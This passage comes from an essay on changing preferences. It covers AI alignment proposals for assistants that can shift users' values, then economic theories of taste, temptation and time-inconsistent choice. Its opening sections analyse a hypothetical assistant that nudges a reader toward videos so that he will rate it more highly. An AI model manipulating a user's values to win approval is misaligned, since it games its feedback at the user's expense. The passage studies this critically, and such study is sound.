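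The case for respecting values that people acquire later is strong. A therapy chatbot that served only its user's original values might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that they would otherwise have come to question. Education also changes what people want, often for the better. Whatever caused the change, the person with the new values has to live with the results.

But if an AI changes someone's values to win approval, the approval is poor evidence that the change was good. The assistant in the first example nudges the reader because he will rate videos at 10 afterwards. It would have the same reason to nudge him if the videos were bad for him.

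We can accept both arguments and say that the assistant shouldn't have nudged the reader but should let him have his videos now that he likes them. On this view, the assistant ignores the values it could create in him when it decides whether to influence him, but goes by the values he actually has when it decides how to serve him. Like Hibbard's design with resets, it judges from a new standpoint after each change, so it has the same incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway.

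The natural-shifts objective removes this incentive by using the values the person would have had without the AI. If the reader's friends lead him to prefer videos, the assistant recommends videos, and it can't raise its score by changing his values. But the objective gives an AI no credit for helping someone develop better values, and it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they call their own choice for the news service somewhat arbitrary.

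ParetoUD permits influence that no possible version of the person would regret. It compares each version's score for the influence only with the same version's score for inaction, so it doesn't need to compare scores between versions. If the reader would choose books on his own, nudging him towards videos lowers the score under his original values from 6 to 4, so ParetoUD forbids the nudge.

The drawback is that a version of the person who will never exist can rule out an action. Suppose Bob asks for a filter to block the few conspiracy theories he still comes across. He would object if he were a believer, and that objection counts because the AI could have turned him into one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that meets the requirement, and suggest that in such cases we should ask whether to build the system at all.

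*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work and agrees that we can't say what an AI should do for people with changing preferences until we decide which preferences count. It argues that the field also lacks an account of how people's evaluations should develop as they interact with a system that adapts to them. It therefore treats how those evaluations change as part of what the AI should get right.

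DR-MDPs can't fully express this idea, because their reward functions don't score changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing this in future work. The reader could then assign −20 to his assistant secretly changing his tastes and 0 to his friends changing them. This would give the assistant a reason not to change his tastes secretly, but no reason to stop his friends from changing them. But if the assistant did change his tastes, he might be glad afterward and raise the −20 to 20. Someone would still have to decide which score to use.

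Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose values change without a theory of how to do it, and they hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable compromises. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that, unlike most friends, can test thousands of messages to find out which ones change people's minds.

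## Whether choices can reveal changing values

To tell whether an assistant has changed someone's tastes, we would probably compare the person's choices before and after. But people also choose differently when prices change, when they learn something or when they gain a skill. Economists have long argued about whether we can use choices to distinguish these causes from a change in values.

Suppose records cost £2 and books cost £1 one year, and the prices are swapped the next. A man buys four records and two books in the first year, then two records and four books in the second. He spends £10 each year, although he could have bought the other year's selection for £8. If he always prefers more records and books to fewer, no fixed utility function on records and books fits both choices.

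Economists call this way of inferring preferences from purchases revealed preference. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, reports that it provides a powerful test of rationality and a natural way to describe changing tastes. But a fixed function on histories can easily fit the man's purchases too, because the value it assigns to his second year can depend on what he did in his first. A year of reading may have made him a better reader, so he now gets more out of each book.

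### Stable tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977) defend this kind of explanation in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is an old maxim meaning "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone, rather than the usual reading that an argument ends once it comes down to a difference in tastes. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, even when the behaviour involves no market price.

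Their method is to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. Households use goods, time and skill to produce what they want, and their utility function over these products never changes. For a music lover in year $j$, the model is

$$U = U(M_j, Z_j), \qquad M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

$M_j$ is the amount of music appreciation she produces and $Z_j$ is everything else she wants. She produces appreciation from hours of listening, $t_j$, and musical skill, $S_j$. Her skill depends on her education, $E_j$, and on how much music she has appreciated before. Stigler and Becker call this skill a form of consumption capital.

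As her skill grows, each unit of appreciation costs her less. Its implicit price is

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour, $MP_j$ is the appreciation that one more hour would produce, and $A_j$ is the value of the time she will save later because listening now builds her skill.

Suppose an hour is worth £12 and produces one unit of appreciation for a beginner and three for an experienced listener. Ignoring $A_j$, the price of a unit falls from £12 to £4. If the amount she wants varies with the inverse square of the price, she will consume nine times as much appreciation and listen for three times as many hours. If it varies with the inverse square root, her appreciation will rise by 73% but her hours will fall by 42%. So she will spend more and more time on music only if her demand for appreciation is sensitive enough to its price.

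With heroin, past use has the opposite effect. Stigler and Becker assume that users want euphoria and that each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a dose comes to produce half as much euphoria, the price of euphoria doubles. A user whose demand for euphoria varies with the inverse square of its price then wants a quarter as much and halves his dose. If his demand varies with the inverse square root, he wants 71% as much, which now takes 41% more heroin. On this account, insensitivity to price causes the addiction, the reverse of what people usually assume. A tax on heroin would then mostly take addicts' money, but a tax on concerts would greatly reduce concert-going.

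Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. An advertisement convinces buyers that a product will give them more of something they already want, such as social prestige, which lowers the perceived price of prestige. They say this account is "more than a simple change in language" because it implies, for instance, that firms facing perfect competition can gain from advertising.

An opinion article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker define changes in taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. The objection is partly fair. Nobody observes musical skill directly in their model, and they let the knowledge that advertising produces be "real or fancied", so almost any effect of an advertisement could count as a lower price. But we can test their claims about addiction, because we can estimate how sensitive people are to prices without first deciding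 whether a habit is harmful. Stigler and Becker also say that their thesis has no direct proof and should be judged by how useful its explanations are. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

*History-Based Choice between Consumption Streams* (Ghazaryan, 2018) discusses an experiment in which 37 undergraduates chose when to have a French dinner. With meals at home on the other weekends, 84% preferred to have it on the second weekend rather than the first. When the third weekend included a lobster dinner, 54% preferred the first weekend. No sum of separate utilities for each weekend can fit someone who switches in this way, because the third weekend is the same whichever option they choose.

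Ghazaryan allows the utility of each meal to depend on the meals before it. He proves that, under mild technical conditions, a sum of such utilities can represent any complete, transitive and continuous preference over a fixed number of meals. So saying only that past consumption affects present utility rules out almost nothing. Stigler and Becker rule out more because they specify how it does.

They also rule out conflicts between a person's present and future selves, so nobody in their model would pay to have an option removed. If we substitute their equations into one another, we get a fixed function of everything the music lover has ever done. She may foresee that she will love opera at sixty, but she has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, a heroin user in the model who accurately foresees the harm and takes the drug anyway is better off than if someone stopped him.

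### Plans that people abandon

People do pay for this, and *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) explains why. In the paper, a person gives a future pleasure a weight $\lambda(d)$ that depends on its delay $d$. Suppose the weight is $1/(1+d)$, with $d$ in days, and the person can have either 10 units of pleasure on day 10 or 15 units on day 12.

| Day of judgment | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 12 |
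|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

On day 0 he plans to wait for the larger pleasure. By day 8 he prefers the smaller one, and on day 10 he takes it. He hasn't learned anything about either pleasure in the meantime.

With geometric discounting, the weight is $k^d$ for some fixed $k$. On day $s$, the ratio of the later option's value to the earlier one's is

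$$\frac{15\,k^{12-s}}{10\,k^{10-s}} = 1.5\,k^2$$

The day $s$ cancels out, so the person never changes his mind. If $k$ is 0.9, the ratio is 1.215 and he waits.

Strotz proves that no other way of discounting by delay has this property in general. For every plan preferred today to still be preferred tomorrow, each passing day must multiply the weights on all future pleasures by the same number. So $\lambda(d+1)/\lambda(d)$ must be the same for every delay, and since $\lambda(0)=1$, the only solution is $\lambda(d)=k^d$. This is a case of the affine condition, with a multiplier of $1/k$.

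The result applies only to discounting by delay. If Strotz gives extra weight to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, that weight doesn't change as the day approaches, so it can't disrupt his plans.

Stigler and Becker, by contrast, argue that stable preferences leave no room for discounting. They describe discounting as a taste for consumption in 1984 that keeps increasing as 1984 approaches. But with geometric discounting, the taste for consumption in 1985 increases in the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way keeps the same plans from year to year, so we don't need to say his values have changed.

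We also can't detect an abandoned plan if we see only what the person did. Suppose a woman has £330 to spend over three days. She weights utility by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for delays of zero, one and two days, and her utility on each day is the logarithm of what she spends that day.

| Day | What she plans on day 0 | What she spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £180 | £180 |
| 1 | £90 | £100 |
| 2 | £60 | £50 |

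On day 1, she weights the last two days 1 and 1/2, so she spends two-thirds of what is left. Foreseeing this wouldn't change what she spends on day 0, so a sophisticated spender and a naive one leave identical records. Someone with fixed weights of 18, 10 and 5 on the three days, who planned to spend £180, £100 and £50 all along, would leave the same record.

Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives general conditions under which naive and sophisticated plans agree and a fixed utility function represents both. But the fixed function predicts the wrong choice if someone offers on day 0 to lock away £60 until day 2. The woman accepts, because the lock makes her follow her plan. Someone with the fixed weights would refuse, because she would rather spend £100 and £50 on the last two days than £90 and £60.

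### Paying to have fewer options

Strotz gives examples of people who accept such offers. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Others joined Christmas Clubs, savings plans with low returns.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, turn this kind of behaviour into a formal test. Earlier models made assumptions about what people expect to do later. Gul and Pesendorfer instead start from choices between menus, which are sets of options for a later time. If someone with fixed values prefers menu $x$ to menu $y$, she should be just as happy with a menu that combines them, $x \cup y$, because she can ignore the options from $y$. They replace this requirement with a weaker one, called No Compromise:

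$$x \cup y \sim x \quad\text{or}\quad x \cup y \sim y$$

where $\sim$ means that she is indifferent. The revealing case is the one in which she prefers $x$ to $x \cup y$ but is indifferent between $x \cup y$ and $y$. She would like to have something from $x$, but she expects to choose something from $y$ if she can.

In the example with 10 and 15 units, let $x$ contain only the later pleasure and $y$ only the earlier one. On day 0, someone who foresees his change of mind values $x$ at 1.15 and $y$ and the combined menu at 0.91 each. He would give up to 0.24 units of present utility to remove the earlier option from the combined menu.

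Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's complete and transitive preferences among menus satisfy No Compromise exactly when a general version of Strotz's model represents them. In this model, one utility function ranks outcomes in advance and others determine later choices.

But choices between menus reveal only what people expect to do. A naive person doesn't pay for commitment, because she expects to follow her plan. Gul and Pesendorfer also look at her later choices to check whether her expectations are right. If they are, removing an option she won't choose can't affect how she values a menu in advance. A naive person fails this test. On day 0, she values the combined menu at 1.15 and would object if someone removed the later pleasure, although on day 10 she would have taken the earlier one anyway.

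People may refuse to bind themselves for other reasons. Strotz thought that people often want to keep their options open because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, models someone who feels temptation even when choosing between menus. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might put off signing up for a programme that would stop him from smoking today. So if someone doesn't bind himself, that is weak evidence that his values are fixed.

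### Temptation as a reason to be bound

Is paying for commitment good evidence that someone's values change? A defender of fixed functions can reply that the person may always have preferred to be bound. We could already fit the agent that sends two letters by giving extra utility to histories in which it had bound itself. Gul and Pesendorfer make a similar suggestion about their own model. They consider someone who chooses between locked savings and savings she can spend at any time. Suppose that in every period she has the same ranking:

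1. Low spending now, with her savings locked
2. High spending now, with her savings unlocked
3. Low spending now, with her savings unlocked

Suppose a person chooses locked savings when she can, but spends heavily if her savings are unlocked. A single ranking of histories fits both choices: locked savings first, unlocked savings with heavy spending second, and unlocked savings without heavy spending third. We therefore don't need separate utility functions for her earlier and later selves to explain what she does.

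Yet it seems odd that low spending is best when her savings are locked and worst when they aren't. Gul and Pesendorfer explain that she may find it too hard to resist spending money that is available. In their model of self-control, a person has a utility $u$ for the options themselves and a measure $v$ of how tempting they are. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\left[u(x) + v(x)\right] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

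Resisting lowers her utility by the difference in temptation between the most tempting option and the one she chooses. Suppose a salad has a utility of 10 and no temptation, while a cake has a utility of 6.

| Temptation of the cake | Salad only | Cake only | Both | What she eats when both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Salad |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 6 | Cake |

When the temptation is 3, she resists the cake but would still prefer a menu without it. The combined menu is worth 7, which is neither 10 nor 6, so she violates No Compromise and Strotz's model can't describe her. When the temptation is 5, she gives in, and her choices match those of someone whose values will change.

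Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this is a general problem. For any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, some self-control preferences fit as well, essentially because temptation can be made strong enough. Some choices show that Strotz's model of changing values is wrong and that temptation explains them better, but no finite set of choices can show that Strotz's model is the better explanation.

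Offering the lock again when the time comes to spend doesn't help distinguish changed values from irresistible temptation. Someone whose values have changed will refuse it because she now wants to spend the money, and someone facing irresistible temptation will also refuse it, because accepting means resisting the money in front of her.

We can at least test whether she simply enjoys being bound. If she does, she should also pay for locks on things she would never buy and doesn't find tempting. If she pays only when the lock removes something tempting, temptation or a change of values is a better explanation.

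The fixed function for self-control has to take account of options the person didn't choose. This may be legitimate. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes a man leaving a discussion with his friend Barbara. He wants to slam the door if she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and to leave quietly if she wouldn't have. He never sees what Barbara would have done, but Perea suggests that we can include it in the consequences of leaving because the man cares about it. Similarly, eating salad while resisting a cake really differs from eating salad when there is no cake, because resisting takes effort.

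The self-control model also avoids the problem that, if people can spend any amount, someone who foresees that her values will change may have no best plan. In one of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, she wants to leave more than 0.5 units for a later period, because otherwise her later selves will behave in a way she doesn't want. But the closer the amount is to 0.5, the better, so she can always improve on her plan by leaving slightly less.

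When temptation is irresistible, the two models differ mainly in what they imply about the person's welfare. Locking her savings helps her earlier self but harms her later self if her values change, whereas it helps her throughout if she is tempted.

### Drifting tastes and slow discoveries

Someone who keeps facing the same menu may also choose different things at different times for no visible reason. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Supplement to “Dynamic Random Utility”*, describe such choices with a set of possible utility functions $U_s$, each with a probability $\mu(s)$. The probability of choosing option $p$ from menu $A$ is

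$$\rho(p;A) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, \tau_s(p,A)$$

where $\tau_s(p,A)$ is 1 if $p$ is the only best option by $U_s$, 0 if it isn't among the best, and otherwise the probability that it wins the tie.

Choices can refute even this model. It requires that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more popular. If 50% of people choose jazz over opera, and adding a folk concert raises jazz's share to 60%, no set of random utility functions fits their choices.

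We can't tell from one set of percentages whether anyone's tastes change. If half the people at a festival choose jazz, they may all be lifelong jazz fans, or everyone may have picked at random. We have to see what the same people choose next. If 90% of those who chose jazz on Friday choose it again on Saturday, their tastes are mostly stable. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) builds on the dynamic model by Frick and colleagues and uses choices after different histories to work out how tastes and beliefs develop. One difficulty is that people's earlier choices affect the options they have later. For example, someone who bought a season ticket for jazz may never have to choose between jazz and opera again.

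Duraj distinguishes two explanations for choices that vary over time. In evolving utility, a person's tastes may change. In gradual learning, a special case of evolving utility, her tastes are fixed but she doesn't know what they are. We can't distinguish the two from choices at a single time.

The economics of music has a similar contrast. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on how people cultivate tastes, mentions both consumption capital and "learning by consuming". A person who keeps going to the opera may be getting better at enjoying it or finding out whether she likes it.

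To see how these differ, let $\tilde u(x)$ be the fixed but unknown utility of $x$, and let $I_t$ be everything the person knows at time $t$. In gradual learning, the utility she uses is her best estimate,

$$u_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde u(x) \mid I_t\right]$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(x) \mid I_t\right] = u_t(x)$$

Her expected utilities form a martingale, as the mug-making machine's probabilities did, so she can't expect her estimate to rise on average.

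Evolving utility doesn't have this restriction. In a simple version, the value of consuming $x$ now and choosing from menu $A$ next time is

$$V_t(x,A) = u_t(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{(y,B)\in A} V_{t+1}(y,B) \;\middle|\; I_t\right]$$

Each pair $(y,B)$ in the menu consists of something to consume at the next step and a menu for the step after that. The function $u_t$ may rise or fall in ways she can predict. Stigler and Becker's music lover fits this description, since she expects to get more from each hour as her skill grows. Erik could fit it too if he used running valuation.

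The formula is a form of running valuation, so one fixed function on histories can represent a person with evolving utility if the histories record her tastes. She isn't in conflict with her future self and wants more options, whereas Strotz's spender would pay to remove one. Suppose she is equally likely to want jazz or opera next month, and the one she wants will be worth 10 units to her and the other nothing. Booking either now is worth 5 units on average and waiting is worth 10, so she would give up as much as 5 units to keep both options. She would do this whether her taste was going to change or she was about to discover what it already was.

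To test for gradual learning, we could ask people which gambles they consider as good as an opera ticket. Suppose everyone at a festival is initially indifferent between an opera ticket and a gamble with a 60% chance of a jazz ticket and a 40% chance of nothing. If we give jazz a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, opera is worth 0.6. After a few performances, half the people value opera at 0.9 and half at 0.3. The average is still 0.6, as gradual learning predicts. If the new values were 0.9 and 0.7, the average would have risen to 0.8, and we might suspect that their tastes had changed.

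The evidence would still not be conclusive. Everyone may have seen the same unusually good production, which could raise all their estimates together. They may also have started with mistaken beliefs, which Duraj's method can detect only when the observer can compare people's choices with what happened. The test also assumes that the value of jazz stays fixed. Suppose opera is worth 6 and jazz 10 on average, but people are about to find out that jazz is worth either 12 or 8. Opera is then worth either 0.5 or 0.75 times as much as jazz, for an average of 0.625 instead of 0.6. Its measured value has risen on average, although nobody's tastes have changed and nobody has learned anything about opera.

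### When information can explain the change

Many apparent changes in values are only changes in belief, as when Miriam learns that she is immune to the flu and loses interest in the vaccine. By contrast, Ainslie's *“Eyes open” self-control* describes impulsiveness as a temporary reversal of preference without new information about what the options are worth.

We can make this contrast more precise. Suppose a person has fixed values, updates her beliefs correctly and is about to receive one of several possible pieces of news, $E_1, \dots, E_n$, which her choice can't affect. Then the value of a future option $a$ is

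$$V(a) = \sum_i P(E_i)\, V(a \mid E_i)$$

If she will prefer $a$ to $b$ whatever she learns, she must already prefer $a$ to $b$. So if she still prefers $b$ while knowing that she will prefer $a$ later, new information can't explain the change.

Fernando is in this position because he knows that he will change his mind about his pension money whatever he learns before he retires. The same is true of the person who wants to wait for 15 units on day 12 but knows that he will take 10 units on day 10 instead. He will learn that day 10 has arrived, but he already knew that it would.

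The music lover prefers television at twenty and opera at sixty, but the test is whether her preferences about the same evening change, and they do not. At twenty, she already wants her evenings at sixty to include opera, because she knows she will have the skill to enjoy it.

New information could usually explain a single surprising change in preference. Suppose a man values a jazz concert in June at 6 and an opera on the same night at 5, but by May he prefers the opera. He may have thought there was a 20% chance of learning that the opera was worth 9 and an 80% chance of learning that it was worth 4, for an expected value of 5. If we followed many people with these beliefs, we would expect about one in five to switch. If four in five did, either their beliefs were badly wrong or something other than information had changed their preferences.

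If gradual learning is possible, information may change someone's preference between two outcomes even when both seem completely described, because the descriptions may leave out the most important fact. For example, a woman who has never heard an opera could read the score and know the whole cast, and still not know whether she would enjoy it.

The same test applies to the reader whose assistant could fill his screen with clips until he preferred videos to books. He might say afterwards that he had discovered how good videos are. But suppose the assistant had told him in advance that he would prefer videos by the end of the month, and he had believed it. If he expected the new preference to reflect a discovery, he would already want videos for the evenings after that month. If he still wanted books for those evenings, then by his own judgment the clips would be changing his values rather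 than informing him.
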